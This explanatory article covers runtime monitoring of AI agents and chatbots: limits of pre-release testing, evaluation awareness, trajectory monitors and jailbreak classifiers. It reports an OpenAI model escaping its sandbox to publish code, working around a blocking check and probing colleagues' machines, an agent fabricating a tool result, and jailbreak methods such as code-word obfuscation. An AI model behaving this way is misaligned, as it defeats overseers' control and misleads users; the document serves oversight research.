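# Monitoring AI conversations and agent trajectories at runtime as a complement to pre-release tests

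## Why can a model pass its release tests and still fail in long use?

Runtime monitoring uses a second system to watch an AI system while people use it. The second system reads what the first one writes and does, and can raise an alarm or step in. Runtime monitoring mostly concerns large language models used as chatbots, which answer a person message by message, or as agents, which carry out a task by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Developers already test both before release, but those tests are mostly short, while a conversation can run to hundreds of turns (a turn is one user message with its reply) and an agent can work for days.

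A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A specification for a travel assistant might include a rule to report only what a tool has returned and to tell the user when a lookup fails. A conformance test checks before release whether the model's behaviour on chosen inputs matches such a rule. For example, a tester could connect the assistant to a hotel search that returns an error, ask for a hotel's address, and pass the model if it reports that the search failed.

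A trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, any visible model reasoning, the tool calls and their results in one run. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a sequence (s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T, a_T, o_T), where s is the agent's state at each step, a is its action and o is what it then observes. In one of the paper's trajectories, which involves no attack or improper request, a user is choosing between three hotels in Miami and the agent looks up the addresses. One lookup times out, but the agent says it has retrieved all the addresses and gives the user one that no tool had returned.

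A model that passes the travel test can still produce that trajectory, because the test covers only a few of the situations in which the rule applies. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment and describes its tests as proxies. Its tests for GPT-6.2 include checks on whether agents bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

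### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes all n of its release tests, and let p be the true share of cases in which it would fail. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is small when p is large, so passing every test is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out every p that gives n passes less than a 5% chance. The cutoff is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the cutoff is p ≈ 3/n.

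The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent tests without a failure. The more exact form is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems that learn by trial and error, uses the same expression at other confidence levels. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) recounts that engineers were certifying mechanical and electrical parts this way long before language models existed.

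If a model passes all 3,000 of its release tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, since a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million live trajectories would contain about 1,000 failures, though the true number may be far smaller, or zero.

Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean tests a regulator would need if they considered an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and started from even odds. The regulator would need 915 for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, 915 tests are within reach of existing practice, but 92,097 are not.

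This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations as live use. Published figures often meet neither condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that developers had reported. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Even a thousand runs of one task, though informative about that task, provide very little evidence about others.

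The mix of situations tested matters even more than the number of tests. Suppose 1% of live trajectories run past 100 turns and no test does. The 3,000 clean tests then bound the failure rate only for the other 99%. If the model failed in every long trajectory, a million live trajectories would include 10,000 of these failures, ten times what the rule of three seemed to permit, and the test results would be the same. Real release tests differ from live use in this way because they are shorter and cover fewer situations, and because models can increasingly recognise them as tests.

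### Length

Longer conversations are more likely to contain a violation even if the model doesn't get worse as they go on. If each turn has the same independent chance q of a violation, the chance of at least one in t turns is 1 − (1 − q)^t. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000, which is about the 95% upper confidence bound after 3,000 single-turn tests with no violations. A 300-turn conversation then has about a 26% chance of containing a violation. A developer who measures violations per message will therefore see a much lower rate than users who have long conversations.

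The chance per turn does not seem to stay constant either. The largest experiment on this point measured how well models do their tasks, not whether they obey a specification. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) took instructions from existing benchmarks and split them into pieces. One instruction asks how much profit a man makes if he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the first message asks only how much profit a friend made on his home, and later messages give the price, the repairs and the rise in value. A second language model played the user and decided which piece to reveal next.

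The team tested each instruction in full, in pieces over several turns, and as a list of all the pieces in a single message. The list was a control to separate the effect of the turns from the effect of the rewording. Fifteen models did six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Each model ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces came in one message, but performance fell by 39% on average when the pieces were spread over several turns. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 93.0 on database queries with the full instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 in the multi-turn conversation.

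Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs got only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. A model would answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on its own wrong answer when the real details arrived. A release test that runs each case once may well get a good run and miss the problem.

The models in that experiment are now old. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the same team repeated the test on newer models and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The cause of the drop is disputed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of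 ability, and report that a method aimed at the misunderstanding recovers much of the loss. Laban's team accepts that simulated users who reveal facts one by one are a stress test, but thinks that real users, who change their minds and give up, would probably get worse results. Whichever explanation is right, a model's score on single messages is a poor guide to how it will perform over a whole conversation.

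Safety behaviour follows the same pattern. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. First-turn results also did not reliably show which models would be safer later. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but more of the conversations it started safely later contained an unsafe answer (96.2% against 70.9%).

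Newer models start with a much lower failure rate, but it still rises in longer conversations. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of chatbots that play a companion, GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate rose from 1.24% in one-turn conversations to 5.39% in seven-turn ones. Across the models tested, 83.58% of failures first appeared after the opening turn. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) shows the same pattern with real rather than scripted users, drawing on ChatGPT conversations in which the first reply breaks no requirement but a later one does.

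There seem to be several reasons, and one is that models can stop following some instructions as a session goes on. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran a scripted debugging session in which the model read a file of rules at turn 2 and then continued working. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number every time. The paper is a single-author preprint that used formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, and one of the four models with results for each rule, Gemma 4 31B, showed no such decline. The results support testing long sessions, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly models stop obeying real prohibitions.

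Small deviations also build up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models by having them edit a document and then undo the edit, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 interactions, the best models of early 2026 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so the damage accumulated in the document and was not caused by a long chat history. A short test would also have missed the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

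Finally, a model acts on its own earlier output, and errors in that output make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple case. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to one half after about 69 steps. The paper then tests whether p stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or remembering. The model has a list of words with numbers attached, receives one word per turn and keeps a running total. The researchers rewrote the chat history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a clean history, and it fell further with every increase in the share of errors.

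Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely free of this last effect, but that does not hold for every kind of long use. In the experiment with split instructions, Laban and colleagues found that performance dropped about as much for the two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others. Unlike the running-total task, that experiment left room for models to guess at every turn, because each request arrived in fragments.

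### Rare and varied situations

A failure that occurs in one trajectory in 100,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests, but it will occur about ten times in a million live trajectories. Making the tests longer doesn't change this. The usual way of choosing tests doesn't help much either, because many tests are based on failures that have already happened. For example, when OpenAI identifies a failure mode, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and tracks the results from one model to the next. Such a set is good for catching the return of a known failure but does little to detect failures that nobody has seen yet.

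In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how likely the next session is to show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. Statisticians face the same problem when counting animal species, and the Good–Turing estimator addresses it by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 3,000 sessions produced six kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%.

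The paper uses this idea to derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary bound does not, because a developer who checks after every test and stops when the number looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. In its basic form, the guarantee still requires test inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as live use. An extension allows other ways of choosing tasks, but it covers only known differences between tests and use, so a developer who doesn't foresee that people will give the model a crystallography file cannot correct for it.

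The document experiment by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, which covered 52 professional fields, shows how much such differences can matter. Python code was the only field where most models finished 20 interactions essentially without loss, and 17 of the 19 did so. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the study's standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. A developer who had tested on code alone would have seen nearly perfect results and had no warning of problems with ledgers, recipes or sheet music.

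### Evaluation awareness

Using more, longer or more varied tests still relies on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would outside one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it could pass any number of tests, and the rule of three would bound its failure rate only in tests.

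Models are recognizing tests more often, and this is becoming harder to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of runs, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the models were recognizing fewer tests.

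Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 16% of a destructive coding test. Anthropic found them in under 1% of real Claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis. The model's internal state therefore differed between the tests and the use they were meant to represent.

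It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In one experiment cited by the paper on unverbalised awareness, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which saying that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The effect probably varies by model and by test, which makes scores harder to interpret. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

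### Watching live use as well

Developers are working on better tests, which can narrow each of these differences. But no test set can include a situation that nobody thought of, and if every test ran for days, there would be time for very few. OpenAI came to this view in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), after a long-running model had failed in internal use in ways that its pre-release tests had not captured.

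The strategy is therefore to keep the release tests and add a trajectory monitor, which reads the record of a run during or soon after it and judges the whole sequence as well as the individual steps. The tests remain the most efficient way to find common failures before users encounter them. The monitor checks the runs people actually start, including ones that last for days and ones no tester would have written. If it detects a problem, it can warn the user or pause or stop the session.

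## What does a trajectory monitor read, and what can it decide?

Software engineers were checking programs as they ran long before language models existed, a practice they call runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace, the record of a run so far, and returns a verdict. The verdict can be a yes or no, or a probability.

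The same definition works for an AI agent. Let τₜ be the trajectory up to step t. A monitor is a function m that turns τₜ into a score m(τₜ), here between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a violation is more likely. The developer chooses a threshold θ, and the monitor flags the trajectory when m(τₜ) ≥ θ. The developer also chooses how the monitor responds to a flag. The mildest response is to log the flag for someone to read later, but the monitor can also warn the user, pause the session, block the next action or call a person to decide. The developer can set several thresholds for one score, so that a score of 0.3 only produces a log entry and a score of 0.8 pauses the session.

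Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate, the share of real violations that the monitor fails to flag, but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags. The chance of at least one error of each kind grows with the length of the run. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of monitors for tool-using agents, gives the chance that at least one violation gets through in H steps as 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where q is the independent chance of a violation at each step and β is the miss rate. In the earlier example of a 300-turn conversation, a blocking monitor that misses one violation in ten cuts the chance of an unblocked one from 26% to about 3%. But if it also flags 1% of acceptable turns, it will wrongly interrupt about 95% of such conversations at least once.

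A blocking monitor has to decide before the agent acts. In the design described by *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor intercepts a tool call, works out what state the call would produce and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor drops the call and sends the agent feedback so it can try something else. An after-the-fact monitor has more time for each decision but can only limit the damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the strength of the controls to the stakes, how reversible the action is, and what the agent's design allows it to do. A late alert helps least when the action is irreversible, and the paper's examples of such actions are moving money, deleting data and sending messages.

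### The record

A monitor can judge only what the record contains. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, points out that the choice of which events to record determines how much anyone can learn about a system and which rules they can state about it. Besides messages, tool calls and results, an agent's record may include the user's approvals, the time of each event, and the state of a file before and after a change.

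Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that missing entries in an agent's record can severely impair a monitor. They ran MonPoly, an existing runtime-verification program, on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants text in emails or web pages to make an agent do something its user never asked for. Each of their five rules required approval before some type of risky action, such as deleting something, transferring money or sending data out.

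None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because the benchmark gives the user only one message, at the start. The rules therefore flagged any run that contained a risky type of action. They caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs. The fault lay in AgentDojo's records, which lacked the approvals that the rules needed. In τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks where the agent must ask before it changes anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. None of the three attack datasets examined had real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule such as "consent expires after 24 hours".

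### From one action to several runs

The smallest unit a monitor can judge is a single action. A per-action check can refuse a payment above a limit or a command on a banned list, and it is simple to audit. It fails when the same action is right in one run and wrong in another. Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs in which a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The final call looks equally normal in both runs, but in one the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, and in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email.

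The researchers compared a rule that flags every transfer with one that flags only transfers to payees missing from the account's history. The second rule flagged fewer ordinary banking runs (24% rather than 44%) but also fewer successful attacks (70% rather than 79%). This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 ordinary runs by many different models.

A sliding window covers only the last few steps or hours, so the amount the monitor reads stays constant however long the run gets. It can catch bursts, such as an agent changing a building's heating three times in six hours. Some window rules require the monitor to count. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that simple temporal logic can express a rule that an alarm must sound within k steps, but cannot directly express a limit on an error rate over a rolling window. The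 main weakness of a window is that it leaves out everything earlier. An instruction from turn 2 is missing at turn 200 unless the developer copies it into every window.

A monitor of the whole run keeps that instruction and everything since. If the rule is exact, the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole run at each step. One of Ray's example policies is that an agent must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and the monitor only has to store whether the user has revoked it. Another limits how much money the agent may send to each recipient per day, so the monitor only has to store a running total for each recipient. If the rule is vague, the monitor has to reread the run, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

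The daily limit also shows why a monitor may have to judge several runs together. An agent that stays below the limit in each of five sessions can still exceed it in total, and so can five agents that share a task. The monitor then needs a reliable way to tell which runs belong together.

### A four-step example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the company's salary file and send suppliers the weekly update, and says that no salary figures may leave the company. The agent then takes four steps.

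| Step | Action | Per-action check | Documents the monitor lists as containing salary data | Trajectory monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the salary file | Allow: the user asked for a summary | Salary file | Allow |
| 2 | Writes a summary in its notes | Allow: the agent may edit its notes | Salary file, notes | Allow |
| 3 | Pastes the notes into the weekly update | Allow: this is an ordinary edit | Salary file, notes, update | Warn |
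| 4 | Emails the update to suppliers | Allow: the user approved these recipients | Salary file, notes, update | Block |

The per-action check finds nothing wrong, since each step is acceptable by itself. The trajectory monitor keeps a list of documents that contain salary data and adds any document into which the agent copies material from a listed one. At step 4 the agent is about to send a listed document to outsiders. A monitor with a two-step window would see the agent paste its notes and send the result, but not where the notes came from.

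Step 3 deserves at most a warning, because the agent could still remove the figures before sending the update. An after-the-fact monitor would judge step 4 correctly, but the suppliers would already have the email.

The example is adapted from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the classic paper on what such monitors can enforce. Schneider's monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the agent reads a file, the monitor enters the second state and blocks every message the agent tries to send. This much simpler monitor would also prevent the leak, but it would stop the agent from sending anything for the rest of the run, even an update without the figures. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser rule it implies, but also forbids some harmless runs.

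### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had the same problem with the model whose failures its release tests had missed. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored its use inside the company. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

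One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

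On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and when an automated check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to do this better. It gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions. It also added a trajectory monitor that reads the session's record as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and can let the model continue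 if the alarm was false.

To evaluate the new system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards running. A replay can show how an agent responds to an intervention, which a monitor's verdicts on old transcripts cannot. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a monitor and face monitors with identical error rates, yet one stops safely when blocked while the other attempts a new violation. Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a very strict blocking monitor. An attack succeeded only without the monitor in 34 tasks, and only with it in 5.

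According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. OpenAI gives three examples. The model started a second coding session with a permissive setting it did not need. It explored other machines on the network without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. The third example looks minor mainly because of the timeout, so the severity ratings may reflect outcomes as much as what the model tried to do.

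OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed, how many violations the monitor caught or how often the monitor raised a false alarm. The model might also not repeat its original misbehaviour in a replay, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly, so a clean replay may mean there was nothing to catch. OpenAI reports the result for the safeguards as a group, so it is unclear how much the monitor contributed.

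OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention, and it was tuning the deliberately cautious first version to interrupt users less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the pause but objected that OpenAI was mostly catching the model's attempts without removing its motivation to make them. He also complained that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier system caught the incident only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The first objection is about training more than monitoring. The second is harder to answer, because some violations are impossible for any monitor to establish from the record it has.

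### What a finite record can settle

During a run, a monitor has only the steps taken so far. It can be certain of a violation only if those steps guarantee that the run breaks the rule, however it continues. Researchers in runtime verification call such a sequence of steps a bad prefix. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, regardless of how dangerous the violation is. The ban on sending out salary figures is a safety property because nothing the agent does after step 4 can undo the disclosure.

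Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, because it must also be able to stop whatever would cause the violation. Ray finds a similar limit for agents whose actions are irreversible, even if the monitor always judges individual actions correctly.

Monitors can detect violations of slightly more kinds of rules than they can enforce. Suppose a rule allows an agent only to read and draft until it asks for approval, and requires it to ask eventually once it has drafted anything. A monitor can detect a violation as soon as the agent sends something before asking. Drafting forever without asking also breaks the rule, but no finite record can prove it, so the rule is not a safety property. Leucker and Schallhart use a rule of this form to correct the belief that monitoring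 suits only safety properties.

Leucker and Schallhart also recommend at least three verdicts: satisfied, violated and inconclusive. For a ban that applies throughout a run, the verdict stays inconclusive until the agent breaks the ban, even after thousands of permitted steps. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the rest of the run will be safe. A monitor's advantage over a release test is that it can keep checking, which they call "testing forever".

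Researchers have begun to write such rules for language models. One rule in *AgentLTL* (2026) requires that every entity named in an agent's answer appear in some tool result. It would catch the agent from the previous section that gave its user a Miami hotel address no tool had returned. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance across several benchmarks for a system that enforces rules about the order of events. It also shows that language models can draft such rules from plain-language policies. But conformance helps only if the rule captures what its author meant. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), which proposes combining language models with runtime verification, warns that the models make mistakes when translating plain language into formal rules and that someone must validate the results.

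Many rules also depend on the meaning of text. A list of tool names cannot settle whether an email contains personal information or whether medical advice is dangerous. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which many of the unsafe cases are of this kind, and the rules caught only 23.6% of the unsafe records. To check rules that depend on meaning, a monitor has to rely on judgements that can be wrong, so it may miss a bad prefix even when one exists.

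### Omissions

An omission is hard to flag because the agent might still do what it has left undone. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. A finite record can prove neither a violation, since the acknowledgement might come next, nor compliance, since a new request might go unanswered. The same is true of a rule that an agent must eventually tell its user about a failed lookup.

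A deadline makes the omission detectable. If the agent must report the failure within ten steps, the monitor can detect a violation once ten steps have passed without a report. Schneider points out that a monitor can detect a missed deadline in seconds but can't enforce the deadline, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is in steps, the monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. Basin, Jugé and colleagues build this distinction into their theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

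Developers can also attach the duty to an action that the agent has to take anyway, so that the omission becomes the forbidden action of finishing too early. In *MENTOR* (2026), an agent must call "done" to end its work, and the monitor blocks that call while the task is incomplete. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents that follow packaged instructions, similarly covers duties that an agent must fulfil before it releases a document or other output. However, blocking an action does not force the agent to do the work. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can forbid every action except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing.

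Ray considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that allows or blocks each action before it happens cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it also blocks agents that would have confirmed. Holding the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve this, but many tools don't support that.

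When no deadline or final action is available, a monitor can still report a suspected violation. Leucker and Schallhart describe a version with "presumably true" and "presumably false" verdicts, which gives "presumably false" while a request is waiting. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) instead uses a monitor that increments a counter each time a rule's verdict is inconclusive. In either case, the developer has to decide how long a wait should trigger an alert.

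### Later harm, hidden effects and intent

Some harm appears only after the run has ended. Suppose an agent switches off a backup to free disk space, and three months later the disk fails. The trajectory includes the change that led to the data loss, but not the loss itself. A monitor can flag the change using a rule such as "never disable a backup without approval", but this rule also forbids many harmless changes. Ferrando proposes using language models to predict how a run is likely to continue, so that a monitor could estimate the chance of a violation before it happens. The paper contains no experiments, and predicting the agent's next steps would not by itself predict a disk failure.

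Other effects occur during the run but outside the record. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, however obscure. This is especially hard for an agent that can run programs, because the record may show the command that started a program but not everything the program did. In OpenAI's speedrun case, even a perfect record of the session would have shown the public entry but not the contestants who copied it.

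A single record can also be insufficient when a rule concerns what an action reveals. For example, an agent negotiating a purchase might be forbidden to disclose the buyer's maximum price of $9,900. If it offers exactly $9,900, it may have given the limit away, or it may have arrived at that figure from market prices. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the agent would have offered under a different limit. Schneider uses information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about a secret, as an example of a policy that depends on other possible runs, so no monitor of individual runs can enforce exactly that policy. A monitor could forbid offers near the limit, but that would also block legitimate offers.

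Intent is similarly hard to determine. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake and one that deletes it to hide a failed test can make the same tool calls. The agent's visible reasoning and its behaviour after a refusal may each help to tell the two apart. The intent of OpenAI's model was easy to identify because its reasoning and its comments to the user included statements that it was trying to circumvent the check. Without those statements, a monitor would have had to infer the purpose from the actions.

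A developer can avoid part of the problem by writing rules about conduct, such as one that forbids an agent from seeking a result by another route after a refusal unless the user agrees. The monitor must still judge what the actions mean to decide whether the agent is using a different sequence of actions to seek the same result.

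## How do classifier-based monitors work?

A classifier, such as a spam filter, sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each input a score. A classifier-based monitor scores a model's messages and actions or checks them against fixed rules. It doesn't write out reasons for its verdicts, so it uses little enough compute to run on every message and action. A trained classifier can also apply rules that depend on the meaning of text.

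Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field.

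### From categories to a threshold

The developer first has to write down what counts as a violation. Anthropic's team used a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include buying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The harmless list is meant to keep the classifier from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry.

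The next step is to obtain labelled examples. Anthropic's team generated them with a language model that had no safety training. The model wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a second model removed any refusals. The team then produced more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. It also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless conversations collected from contractors. Since the team chose the category before the model wrote each example, the examples didn't need to be labelled afterwards. To cover a new danger, the team only has to edit the constitution and generate new data. However, the team warns that training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse.

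The team then trained existing language models on these examples to predict the label. Larger classifiers and more training data both raised the share of attacks caught at a given false-alarm rate.

The last step before use is to set the threshold. Suppose a developer will accept false alarms in 0.1% of harmless conversations. They can score 10,000 harmless conversations and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. They then score a set of known attacks, and the share that falls below the threshold is the miss rate. Sharma and colleagues had two classifiers, so they tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. One limit was a 0.5-point increase on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

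A threshold set this way guarantees the chosen false-alarm rate only on traffic that resembles the sample. Anthropic later set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of its own production traffic.

### Scoring a reply as it appears

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a classifier that checked only the finished reply would often flag harmful text after the user had seen it. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's input, and a second rescores the reply after every token. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply.

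A classifier that scores a reply as it is being generated is harder to train, because each label describes the whole reply, while the classifier has to judge its beginning. A dangerous answer and a harmless one may share the same first paragraph. Let z_τ be the classifier's raw output after token τ, and σ the function that turns it into a probability. Early in training, the prediction after t tokens is the current score, σ(z_t). Training then shifts gradually to the highest score so far, max σ(z_τ) over all τ ≤ t. This matches how the system is used, since it stops a reply as soon as any score crosses the threshold. Starting with the highest score would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would provide a learning signal.

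To check whether the classifier stops replies early enough, the team cut off each blocked reply at the token where its score crossed the threshold. In 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 of these fragments already contained harmful information. During testing, a bug in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. This bug produced the only report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak.

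### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, Anthropic had set the prototype's thresholds so cautiously that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a product.

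A later, more practical version for chemical weapons used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless categories. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. With a constitution that covered all four types of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the refusal rate depends heavily on how much the categories cover. The bounty hunters never attacked either improved version directly, so the 95% figure is weaker evidence of protection against a determined human attacker than the prototype's result.

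The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team estimated this from Anthropic's prices and the average length of real exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The classifiers therefore mostly process the user's side of the conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, and further testing revealed a weakness in the design.

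### Reading both sides of an exchange

The 2025 system checked the user's input and the model's output separately, so an attacker could hide harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a question across a long document, such as a code file, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. Each piece looks harmless to the input classifier. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to use code words, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the reply would take it to be about flavorings.

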